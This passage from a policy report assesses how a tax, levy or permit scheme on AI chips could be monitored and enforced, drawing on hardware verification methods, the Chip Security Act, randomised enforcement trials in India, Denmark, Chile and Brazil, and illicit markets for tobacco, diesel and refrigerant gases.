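The method also depends heavily on the reference recording of declared work. When Kimpson left one kind of work out of the reference, the monitor raised an almost constant alarm during that work. A verifier would notice that, but other flaws in the reference made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and occasionally test the monitor on known training work. One visit isn't enough, because with a reference from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same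 kind of work on other days.

The two methods need different kinds of cooperation. A cloud company can take Rahman and Tajdari's readings from chips it rents out, because it, not the customer, controls the machines. An owner that runs its own chips could report false readings. To prevent that, the chip would need protected counters, monitoring software that the owner can't replace and a secure way of sending the results. Kimpson's probe doesn't rely on the owner's software, but somebody has to install it, protect it and get access to the chip to make the reference recordings.

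Both methods work only on hardware that has already been found, since one reads counters inside the chip and the other measures its power supply. Both are also meant to detect training passed off as other work, so they don't establish whether a regulator could catch an operator passing off other work as training, which Bornstein and Bedi's cap would reward.

### Which meters are ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. The table lists the ones most relevant to a tax or subsidy.

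| Method | Ansari's rating | What the authority learns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Chip-hours rented | Machines that firms own |
| Site electricity meters | Usable now for rough checks | How much computing a site might do | AI looks much like other heavy computing |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Which chips are present that day | Labour, and sites that nobody has found |
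| Analysis of trade data | Usable now | How chips move between countries | Individual owners |
| Chip register | Near-term | Who has each chip, and where | Chips sold before it began |
| Location checks by signal timing | Near-term | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it, and for what |
| Meter inside the chip | Needs research and development | Operations performed | Chips made without one |

A meter inside the chip would suit a levy on use best. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance that falls as it computes, and the chip stops working when the allowance runs out. A levy could then work like prepaid electricity, with owners buying more allowance to keep their chips running, and the authority wouldn't need to know where the chips were.

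The extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes, and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. A government that started now might therefore have a useful system between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, though older chips would still lack meters. The system would also create a political problem because whoever issues the allowances could switch off other countries' chips.

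H100s already contain counters that record operations. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but their designers built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest protection against an owner who wants to cheat. They seem most useful for cloud companies that have no reason to falsify the readings.

### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register is fairly practical for new chips because so few companies handle them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC also dominates the packaging of AI chips, and that only three companies make the special memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it.

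A register goes out of date when chips are moved, so the authority also needs to know if a chip has moved. One method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

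The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to identify the country that could tax a chip, though not the building, and it might not distinguish Singapore from the southern tip of Malaysia. If a chip doesn't respond to a check, the authority learns even less, since the owner may have moved it, unplugged it or thrown it away.

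Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on customers' servers to send readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and customers can use it to prove which chips they have and where, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. Nvidia hasn't said when it will start requiring overseas cloud companies to use the tool. It also hasn't disclosed any penalties for ignoring the requirement, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports. The 100,000 chips that the tool covers belong to customers who agreed to install it, and those customers are probably not the ones most likely to hide chips.

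The Chip Security Act may soon make something similar compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it to the defence bill, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but Congress had not published the final text as of 4 December.

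In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is easier to believe because Nvidia decided to make its own tool compulsory for some customers.

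The draft that Foster discussed would allow inspections, statements by companies or location signals. An inspection can give a tax office a list of chips at a named company's address, which is close to what a yearly fee needs. A location signal gives only a rough position, and a company's statement is no better than an ordinary tax return. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the March text specifies "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced.

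The act would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These third-party reports could help a tax office if the law allowed the government to share them. But the act is meant to stop chips reaching countries such as China, so an exported chip that stayed with its approved owner would comply however much computing it did.

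### Why the relevant site keeps shrinking

As algorithms improve, dangerous training jobs need less hardware, so a safety regulator has to find smaller sites. The same improvement makes a registration threshold less effective. Suppose a dangerous training job needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, an amount that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, the job would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, too few for open-source detection to work well.

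Better chips speed this up. If they also cut the power needed for the same work by 30% every year, the job's demand falls from 100 megawatts to 10 in about 19 months. Training methods that need less communication between chips also make the size of a single site a less reliable guide to what its operator can do.

This trend matters less for a tax meant to raise revenue or reduce total use than for a safety rule. Such a tax only has to cover most computing, and most AI chips are in large data centres. The tax base doesn't shrink if developers use better algorithms to build more capable models on the same number of chips. A safety rule can fail because of one site, and the number of sites large enough to matter grows every year.

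### What each instrument would need

A levy at a chip's first sale needs far less monitoring than a levy on use, because the authority would deal mainly with a few chip companies and wouldn't have to find data centres or meter anything. It could also check a company's declared sales against the memory and packaging that its suppliers sold it. Many of those suppliers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a country acting alone might have to rely on customs records instead.

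A yearly ownership fee would also apply to chips sold before it began, if the authority knew who had them. Large companies would be fairly easy to bill, given how many chips Epoch has traced without any legal powers. Small owners would be harder to bill, and an authority might reasonably exempt them if finding them cost more than the fee.

Chip-hours are difficult to meter for a levy when companies own the machines. Until protected meters become common, the authority would have to combine companies' returns with electricity readings and inspections. That might reveal a firm that declares half its use, but a firm that declares 90% would be hard to distinguish from an honest one with slightly inefficient cooling.

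Tradable permits for computing need the same measurements, and Christoph's permits for high-stakes training would also require finding each training run. That is a reasonable goal for runs using 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, the scheme would depend on cloud companies, electricity suppliers and informants.

The new ways of checking a chip's work require the owner to accept a probe or a protected meter, so they suit subsidies and refundable deposits better than taxes. Many companies would probably accept an inspector and a few reference recordings to get back a deposit of $7,500 per chip, though a laboratory with valuable trade secrets might prefer to lose the money.

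## Field experiments on incentives where enforcement is weak

Nobody has run an experiment with a tax or permit on AI chips. But economists have worked with governments that had trouble enforcing pollution limits and taxes, in trials that randomly chose which factories or taxpayers would face a new rule. Those chosen differed from the rest only by chance at the start, so a large difference afterwards is probably an effect of the rule. These trials are the strongest evidence on how much incentives depend on monitoring.

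### A permit market in Surat

The trial closest to a compute permit scheme took place in Surat, a city of 7 million people in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there, mostly in the textile trade, burn coal to make steam. The law limits the concentration of particulates (soot and dust) in their chimney gas, but inspectors came only occasionally, and about 30% of the plants exceeded the limit. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state regulator moved 162 large plants, chosen by lottery, into a permit market and left 156 under the old rules. The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the COVID-19 lockdown.

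The regulator required plants in both groups to install continuous monitors, which measured the total weight of particulates leaving the chimney. It then capped the market plants' combined emissions, initially at 280 tons a month, and issued permits for one kilogram each. Plants received 80% of the permits free, in proportion to their boiler capacity, and could buy the rest at auction. Plants traded permits at prices between 5 and 100 rupees, and the regulator kept the price above the 5-rupee floor by buying back spare permits.

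Each plant also had to pay a deposit before trading began, usually 200,000 rupees. A plant that still held too few permits a week after the period ended lost 200 rupees for each missing permit and had to top up the deposit. The highest market price during the trial was about 16 rupees. At that price, a plant that cared only about money would buy its permits if it thought the chance of being caught was above 8%, and a working monitor makes that chance far higher.

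Two plants ran short of permits in the first period. One paid its fine from its deposit. The other lacked 3,260 permits and hadn't paid a deposit, so the regulator ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. Over the whole trial, plants held enough permits 99% of the time, or 97% without the extra permits that the regulator gave to plants still closed after the lockdown. Greenstone and colleagues think compliance was high because the regulator fined violators immediately and had no discretion over the amount.

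The plants in the market also polluted less than those in the comparison group. The size of the difference depends on how one fills in missing monitor data, which were more common in the comparison group. The percentages and intervals below are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Months with no readings | Cut in emissions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 18% | 4% to 29% |
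| Filled with the same chimney's average | 25% | 13% to 35% |
| Filled with the group's average for that month | 27% | 18% to 35% |

Greenstone and colleagues give the range as 20–30%, which is slightly high because their estimates are in logarithms.

Trading also made the cuts cheaper. In one pair of plants, the first could remove another kilogram for about 6 rupees and the second for about 14, so both gained if the first made the cut and sold its permit to the second. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading lowered the running costs of pollution control across the market by 11% for the same total emissions. They inferred this from the plants' 8,433 bids rather than by comparing the two groups' spending, so the estimate assumes that plants bid what a cut would cost them.

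### What the monitors did and didn't do

Both groups had monitors, so the trial tests a permit market where monitoring already exists, and its results don't show what a market would do without it. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of trading, because the market plants faced automatic fines and ended up with a tighter limit. The regulator had set the first cap by assuming that every plant always ran at full capacity. It cut the cap to 170 tons after monitoring produced better figures and permit prices turned out low.

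In an earlier randomised trial, the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. Indian rules let the regulator penalise a plant only based on samples an inspector took in person, so a high monitor reading couldn't lead directly to a fine. In the market, the same kind of reading determined how many permits a plant needed. Location reports under the Chip Security Act could put a tax office in the position the Gujarat regulator was in before the market, able to see the data but not to charge anyone based on it.

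The rule for missing data would work well for compute too. When a plant's monitor stopped reporting, the regulator filled the gap with a high figure, and raised that figure as the gaps grew. Plants in the market therefore had a reason to keep their monitors running. A levy on chip-hours could treat a chip that stopped reporting as if it were running around the clock, so that its owner couldn't save money by disconnecting the meter. As in Surat, the authority would need a way to excuse owners whose machines really were switched off.

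Monitoring cost about $5,000 per plant per year, which was more than a typical plant's permits were worth. At 11 rupees a permit, roughly the average bid, those came to about $1,900 a year (assuming 70 rupees to the dollar). Monitoring was still worthwhile for its health benefits. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel, and cutting emissions by 30%, would cost $3.9 million a year and produce benefits from longer lives worth at least 25 times as much. For compute, payments could more easily cover the cost of monitoring, because the firm with 1,000 chips would owe $4.38 million a year under the 50-cent levy.

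But the small sums in Surat are also a reason to be cautious about the 99%. The average plant in the comparison group spent about $350,000 a year on electricity, so plants had little reason to cheat over permits worth $1,900. A levy of 50 cents an hour on a chip that rents for $2 an hour would raise its price by 25%, and firms would go to more trouble to avoid that.

An older market in Chile also aimed to reduce particulates, but Chile couldn't monitor them well, so it regulated boiler capacity instead. Plants got no credit for cleaning their chimney gas or changing fuel, which were the cheap ways to pollute less, and the market eventually disbanded. A yearly fee per chip has the same weakness if the aim is to change how people use chips, because the fee doesn't depend on use.

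### Who pays the auditor

Where no meter is available, an authority has to rely on people, who may have reasons to overlook violations. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some never took them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement for two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit and randomly assigned half to the new arrangement. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced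 visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings (a "back-check"), and in the second year the auditor's pay depended partly on how well the two sets of readings matched.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new scheme reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully on plants in the new scheme, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

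Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. That makes sense, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Every plant in the scheme got the whole package, so the trial can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The back-checks may matter most for compute, because the vigilant payment in Bova's model requires a way to find out what an auditor missed, and back-checks provide one.

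Some compute proposals would have firms checked by companies they pay, as under the old audit system in Gujarat. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the token counts of AI developers, who are their customers. A cloud company that reported a large developer honestly might lose it to a competitor, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat might have lost a plant's business. A tax office could instead assign the auditors and pay them from the levy. Back-checking is harder with chips than with chimneys because chips can be moved. If a second inspector counts 100 fewer chips a fortnight later, the auditor may have invented the first count, or the firm may have moved the chips in between. The inspectors would need to record serial numbers as well as totals.

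### Why more inspections changed little

The same regulator also sent its own inspectors, though not often. In another experiment, it doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

In a working paper on the trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report that plants that received extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking a standard. But the extra inspections did not find more of the extreme polluters, and the regulator imposed serious penalties almost only on those plants. In the terms of the tax model, doubling the inspections raised the chance of detection, p, but the penalty F for an ordinary violation stayed close to zero, so the expected penalty pF barely changed.

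When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This ratio comes from a simulation they fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that random visits had only a weak effect. They also find that the regulator knew little about which plants polluted most, so even poor information seems to have made inspections much more useful.

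This suggests that Christoph's permit scheme for compute relies too heavily on random audits. An authority with a hundred inspectors would probably do better to follow up tips, unusual electricity bills and large chip purchases. It would also have to fine the ordinary cheats it found, since a firm that hides 300 chips and gets only a warning letter will keep hiding them.

### What third parties report

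Reports from employers on wages and from banks on interest give tax offices information more cheaply than inspectors do. A Danish trial shows that people evade little tax on income reported this way. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both groups.

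The audits showed that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported, but on 37% of the income that no third party had reported, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Third parties reported 95% of all income. These figures imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the evasion came from the 5% that third parties didn't report.

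Some of the gap may have other causes. The lottery determined who was audited but not whose income had a third-party record, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways too. The auditors also didn't find everything, and they probably missed more where they had no records to check against.

The randomised comparisons test the effect of detection. People whom the tax office had audited declared more self-reported income the next year, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit. Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. These results match the theory of tax evasion and suggest that an authority can influence behaviour fairly cheaply by announcing audits, at least among people who believe the announcement.

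Rented chips resemble wages in this respect, and chips that a firm owns and runs for itself resemble self-employment income. The firm that hides 300 of its 1,000 chips under-declares by 30%, which is close to the Danish rate for income without records. At the Danish rates, operators would hide about 19% of all chip-hours if half had a reliable third-party record, and about 2% if 95% did. There is no reason to expect the exact rates to carry over to compute, but the share of compute with a record would probably affect compliance with a levy more than the frequency of audits would.

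Third-party reports work only if the third party doesn't join in the evasion. According to a review on the economics website VoxDev, a firm can agree with its employees or business partners to hide income, but the agreement gets harder to keep as more people know about it. A large data centre has many employees, suppliers and lenders, while a small one may have only a handful.

### Receipts in Chile

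Value-added tax (VAT) makes firms report on one another. Each firm charges tax on its sales and deducts the tax it paid on its purchases. Suppose the rate is 20%, and a shop buys goods for $100 before tax and sells them for $150. It owes $30 on the sale but can deduct the $20 in tax it paid its supplier if it has a receipt. The shop therefore insists on the receipt, and the tax office can compare it with what the supplier declared.

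Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether this paper trail deters evasion, using two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. In one, the tax authority told some firms that it would monitor them more closely. The announcement had less effect on transactions that already had a paper trail, as one would expect if the trail was already deterring evasion. Enforcement against one firm also increased compliance by its suppliers, so an authority that checks a firm near the end of the supply chain can improve the records of firms it never visits.

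A compute levy could copy this design. A cloud company might pay the levy on every chip-hour it supplies, and a developer that resold the computing inside a chatbot might deduct that amount if it had an invoice. The developer would then want its chips to come from a declared source. A firm at the end of the chain, which uses the computing itself, would lack this incentive because it has nothing to deduct the levy from. The tax office would also have to guard against false invoices, since firms could use them to reduce their tax.

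### Paying customers for receipts in São Paulo

VAT also has an enforcement gap at the final sale, because shoppers can't deduct the tax and so have no use for a receipt. In a blog post, *Incentivizing consumers against tax evasion*, the economist Joana Naritomi calls this the "last mile problem". To address it, the Brazilian state of São Paulo gave shoppers who asked for a receipt part of the tax back, along with lottery tickets. They could also check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and file a complaint if it hadn't.

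*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) finds that firms' reported sales rose by at least 21% over four years. Firms also reported higher expenses, which reduced the gain, but tax revenue net of the rewards still rose by 9.3%. The study is a quasi-experiment rather than a randomised trial. The programme covered the whole state, so Naritomi compared retailers, which it affected strongly, with wholesalers, which it affected less. Anything else that helped retailers more than wholesalers in those years could account for part of the increase.

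This evidence is still useful for compute because shoppers and shops could have colluded. A shop could offer a discount to customers who didn't ask for a receipt, just as a hosting company with undeclared chips could split the unpaid levy with its customers. If the company passed on half of a levy of 50 cents an hour, few customers would give up 25 cents an hour for a reward of 5 cents. But the company needs every customer to stay quiet, and if it has 20, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Naritomi's results are consistent with this, since the threat of a complaint seems to have influenced shops.

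However, São Paulo could draw on a very large number of shoppers. A hidden cluster that trains its owner's model has no customers, so employees are the most likely informants, and the rewards in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would suit them better.

### Everybody was already on a list

Researchers can randomly assign only the people and firms they know about. The Surat plants came from a list at the regulator's local office, and each had a boiler above a minimum size and a chimney at least 24 centimetres wide, because a monitor wouldn't fit on a narrower one. The Gujarat audit trial used plants that were already legally required to submit audits. The Danish sample consisted of people who file tax returns, so the 0.3% and 37% figures leave out anyone who files nothing. The Chilean tax authority could write only to firms it had an address for.

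The factories and shops also couldn't easily move. A plant has a boiler, a chimney and a workforce, and Gujarat can cut off water and electricity to any plant that fails to submit its audit. Chips are much easier to move, and a developer can instead send its work to a data centre in another country. None of the trials measured how many firms would leave the register if staying on it became expensive. If a Surat plant had shifted some of its production to an unlisted boiler, the monitors would have recorded the shift as a cut in pollution.

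The trials are therefore a fairly good guide to how a firm with 1,000 chips at a known address decides how many to declare, but almost no guide to clusters that nobody has listed. A government could find out how common such clusters are by adapting the Danish method to inspect a random sample of electricity customers instead of taxpayers. If inspectors visited 500 randomly chosen customers that draw more than a megawatt and found no unregistered chips, the government could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such customers had any. In a country with 20,000 such customers, there could still be more than 100 unregistered sites.

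## Markets where taxed or capped goods compete with untaxed supply

Markets for cigarettes, fuel, refrigerant gas and cannabis are better evidence than the field experiments of how untaxed suppliers affect a tax or a cap. Many untaxed sellers in these markets aren't on any list, while the factories and taxpayers in the experiments were listed before the trials began. But the market evidence is observational, and governments often changed taxes and enforcement at the same time, which makes their effects harder to separate.

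### How large Australia's untaxed tobacco market is

In September 2025, Australia's cigarette excise was just under A$1.50 per cigarette, or about A$30 for a pack of 20, according to the *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025). Watts, in *How Big Tobacco's Political Influence Is Growing*, puts a legal budget pack at around A$40 and the cheapest illicit packs at A$7 to A$10. Without excise and sales tax, the legal pack would cost about A$6.

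Official bodies disagree widely about how much of the cigarette market is untaxed, mainly because they measure it differently. Surveys can underestimate the share because some people won't admit to buying illegal cigarettes. According to PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, survey data put the illicit share at about 4% in 2016 and 10% in 2022–23.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) estimates the size of the illicit tobacco market by adding up the channels through which the tobacco reaches smokers. It put the illicit share at 25% in 2023–24, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis*. But the ATO calls its own figure unreliable in *Reliability of the tobacco tax gap estimate* (2025), because early results from wastewater research suggested a much larger market. An authority that counted unregistered chips by adding up the smuggling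 routes it knew about could also undercount them.

The Commissioner estimates total consumption and subtracts legal imports. The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses a similar method in *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026). It starts with the traces of nicotine in sewage at 60 treatment plants, which serve about 60% of the population. It then subtracts the nicotine in legal tobacco, which it estimates from sales and tax records, and uses a statistical model to divide the rest among illicit cigarettes, vapes and other products.

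| Estimate | Period | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys (PHCC) | 2022–23 | 10% |
| Supply channels (ATO) | 2023–24 | 25% |
| Consumption minus legal imports (ITEC Commissioner) | 2024–25 | 50–60% |
| Wastewater (ABS), same period and products as the Commissioner | 2024–25 | 69% |
| Wastewater (ABS), all nicotine products | 2025 | 80% |

The ABS series began at 12% in 2017, so it shows a large increase as well as a high level. The Australian Institute of Criminology estimates 55%, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Illicit Tobacco Costs Australia $6.8B, Report Says* (2026). This probably isn't independent evidence, because the percentage and the market value are both the same as in the Commissioner's middle estimate.

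Australian tobacco excise revenue fell from A$16.3 billion in 2019–20 to A$7.7 billion in 2024–25, according to Tobacco Reporter. Shteyman's *Up in smoke* reports a forecast of A$4.1 billion for 2025–26. The Commissioner estimates that illicit sales cost A$7.7 billion to A$11.8 billion in lost revenue in 2024–25. This estimate assumes that smokers would buy just as much at the legal price, and the loss would be half as large if they bought half as much.

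### Why the tax stopped controlling consumption

In the invented compute market, a tax reduced total use even though operators evaded part of it. In Australia, the price of legal tobacco almost tripled between 2016 and 2025, yet the ABS estimates that nicotine consumption per person rose by 22% between 2017 and 2025.

These results are compatible, because the invented levy also stopped limiting total use once concealment was cheap enough. The same now seems true for many Australian smokers, who can buy another untaxed pack for much less than a legal one. The ABS estimates that illicit prices have stayed fairly flat, though it models them from import prices rather than observing them.

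The tax may still have persuaded many people to quit. Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026) reports that 5.6% of people aged 14 and over smoked daily in 2025, down from 8.3% in 2022–23. Nicotine consumption could still have risen if the remaining smokers smoked more or if people vaped more. Some smokers may also have lied in the survey.

Smuggling tobacco into Australia can remain profitable even though authorities seize a large share of it. They seized a record 2,244 tonnes of tobacco in 2024–25, while the ITEC Commissioner's figures imply that smokers used between 3,900 and 6,000 tonnes of illicit tobacco, so authorities seized between 27% and 37% of the illicit supply. If a pack costs A$2 to make and ship, losing one pack in three raises the cost of each pack that gets through to A$3, and it still sells for A$7 or more.

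Fines for tobacco and vapes totalled A$27.6 million, equal to about 0.5% of criminals' net profit from tobacco alone, which was A$5.6 billion in the Commissioner's middle estimate.

### Queensland's crackdown

Australia's tobacco excise is a federal tax, so it is the same in every state. When Queensland introduced tougher enforcement laws in November 2025, legal cigarette sales there rose 55% in the first month and stayed at least 40% above their earlier level for the next six months, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026). National sales stayed almost flat. Queensland has issued more than 300 closure orders against shops and penalises landlords.

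This is good evidence that enforcement can shift buyers to taxed goods without a tax cut. If legal tobacco had 45% of the market beforehand and total consumption didn't change, a 40% rise in legal sales would take its share to 63%. If it had only 31%, as the ABS figures imply, its share would reach 43%. However, the sales data come from major retailers, so some of the increase may be legal sales that moved from the closed shops.

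National figures are less convincing. *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows*, an article compiled partly with AI by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the Commissioner's latest estimate of illicit tobacco is 5,893 tonnes, down from 5,972 the year before. The government credits its crackdown for this first fall in years. But 5,972 tonnes was the top of the previous year's range, and the bottom of the range rose from about 3,900 tonnes to 4,453. Unless the Commissioner has revised the earlier figures, the market could have grown or shrunk.

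The federal opposition would rather cut the excise by 80%, which would bring the average price of a legal pack down to between A$16 and A$26. Julian Hill, the assistant minister for customs, told the news agency AAP that illegal cigarettes would be cheaper even with no excise, according to its report in The Queenslander. At Watts's prices, legal packs would still cost A$6 to A$19 more than illegal ones after an 80% cut.

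Industry-funded work should be treated separately. Ritchies IGA, a supermarket chain that sells legal cigarettes, commissioned modelling which found that cutting excise to its 2019 rate and strengthening enforcement would together raise revenue by A$3.1 billion over the government's forecast period, according to Medianet (2026). This doesn't show that the tax cut alone would raise revenue.

### Cutting the tax or tracking the packs

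By 1993, smuggled cigarettes made up perhaps 30% of the Canadian market. Many were Canadian brands that manufacturers had exported untaxed to the United States and smugglers had brought back. In February 1994 the federal government and several provinces cut their tobacco taxes, roughly halving the price in Ontario and Quebec. Smuggling fell sharply, and tax revenue also fell. *The effect of tobacco tax cuts on cigarette smoking in Canada* (Hamilton et al., 1997) found that smoking declined more slowly in the provinces that cut taxes than in those that didn't.

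Tobacco companies had an interest in this outcome. Watts notes that they paid the largest criminal fines in Canadian history for their part in the smuggling, which had strengthened the political case for lower taxes. Having few manufacturers makes a market easier to control only if they don't profit from untaxed supply.

Britain kept raising cigarette prices and spent more on enforcement, including customs scanners and duty marks on packs. *Beyond the headlines*, a 2026 report by the British anti-smoking group ASH, finds that the number of illicit cigarettes smoked has fallen by almost 90% since 2000, while prices have more than tripled. Part of that fall reflects less smoking overall. But an analysis by KPMG for the tobacco company Philip Morris International put counterfeit and contraband at 32.3% of consumption in 2025, according to Asian Trader's *Illicit cigarette market hit record high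 in UK* (2026). ASH says manufacturers exaggerate the illicit market threefold. Because ASH and Philip Morris International both have a stake in the debate, the trend is more reliable than either side's estimate of the market's size.

Kenya is a clearer example of tracking. In 2013 its tax authority began putting stamps with scannable codes on cigarette packs, so inspectors could check a pack in a shop against the factory's records. According to a 2019 World Bank review of illicit tobacco, the untaxed share fell from about 15% to 5%, even though cigarettes there were not cheap. Inspections also increased, which may explain some of the drop.

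These gains can be lost. In South Africa the illicit share of the cigarette market grew from less than 10% before 2010 to more than 55% in 2020 and afterwards, according to Econ3x3's *Illicit cigarettes make up more than half the market* (2026). The government banned tobacco sales for almost five months in 2020, and many smokers who found illegal suppliers during the ban seem to have stayed with them. Estimates of the illicit share are disputed here too. British American Tobacco puts it at about 75% and University of Cape Town researchers at about 60%, according to Bhekisisa, a South African health news organisation.

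### Red dye in untaxed diesel

The United States taxes diesel for lorries but not heating oil, which is almost the same fuel. A dealer could once buy fuel as heating oil and sell it to lorry drivers, and an inspector who sampled a lorry's tank couldn't tell the difference. To prove the fraud, investigators had to follow invoices through a chain of companies, some of which might have vanished.

In October 1993 the federal government began requiring suppliers to dye untaxed fuel before it left the storage terminal, so inspectors could identify it by dipping a tube into a tank and looking for red. A trucker caught with dyed fuel faced a penalty of $10 a gallon or $1,000, whichever was greater. The federal tax was 24.4 cents a gallon, so evasion became unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeded about 2.4%.

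Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26% after the regulatory change, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. They inferred evasion from this shift. Truckers had no reason to drive that much more, and households had no reason to use that much less heating oil, so much of the fuel previously sold as heating oil had probably gone into lorries. The shift was larger in states with higher diesel taxes, where evasion had been more profitable, and in states where audits were likely to be more expensive.

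The federal tax rose by 4.3 cents in the same month, but that should have reduced taxed sales. New sulphur limits for road diesel, which began at the same time, are a more serious complication, but they don't easily explain why the change was larger where taxes were higher. Marion and Muehlegger also found signs that evaders later developed other methods, so the dye didn't end evasion.

The dye made each inspection far more likely to reveal a violation. In the tax model, that raises p without changing the tax, the fine or the number of inspectors. The government marked the exempt fuel rather than the taxed fuel. A compute tax could likewise mark chips that buyers get tax-free for university research, so that finding one in a commercial data centre would prove a violation. But fuel that never passes through a terminal gets no dye and looks legal. The method therefore depends on controlling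 the places where the product enters the market, and it would do nothing about unmarked chips already in use.

### Europe's cap on refrigerant gases

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used mainly in refrigeration and air conditioning, and most trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Since 2015 the European Union has capped the amount of HFCs that companies can put on its market, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and has issued quotas to producers and importers. In 2018 the cap fell from 93% to 63% of its baseline. Prices had already risen several-fold in anticipation, which made smuggling much more profitable.

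In *Doors Wide Open* (2019), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, compared customs data with quotas and estimated that companies had illegally put 16.3 million tonnes CO2e of HFCs on the market in 2018, about 16% of the quota. The consultancy Oxera, working for European chemical producers, compared China's reported exports with Europe's reported imports and estimated that the illegal trade could have reached at most about a third of the quota. Both organisations wanted tougher enforcement, and mismatched trade statistics can reflect errors as well as crime.

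HFC prices fell again after 2018 although the cap stayed tight. Malik's theory predicts that cheating will lower the permit price in this way, but stockpiles and a switch to other gases would have had the same effect.

A new EU regulation took effect in March 2024. Since 2025 companies have had to pay €3 for each tonne CO2e of quota, or about €4.30 per kilogram of R-134a, a common refrigerant. The cap will fall to zero by 2050. Member states must also set maximum fines of at least five times the market value of the gas, or eight times for a repeat offence within five years. If courts always imposed the fivefold fine, a 20% chance of detection would make smuggling unprofitable, even for someone who got the gas for free. But typical fines are usually below the maximum, and both estimates of the illegal trade predate the new rules.

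Inspectors in Europe can also identify some illegal HFCs without testing the gas, because Europe bans disposable HFC cylinders.

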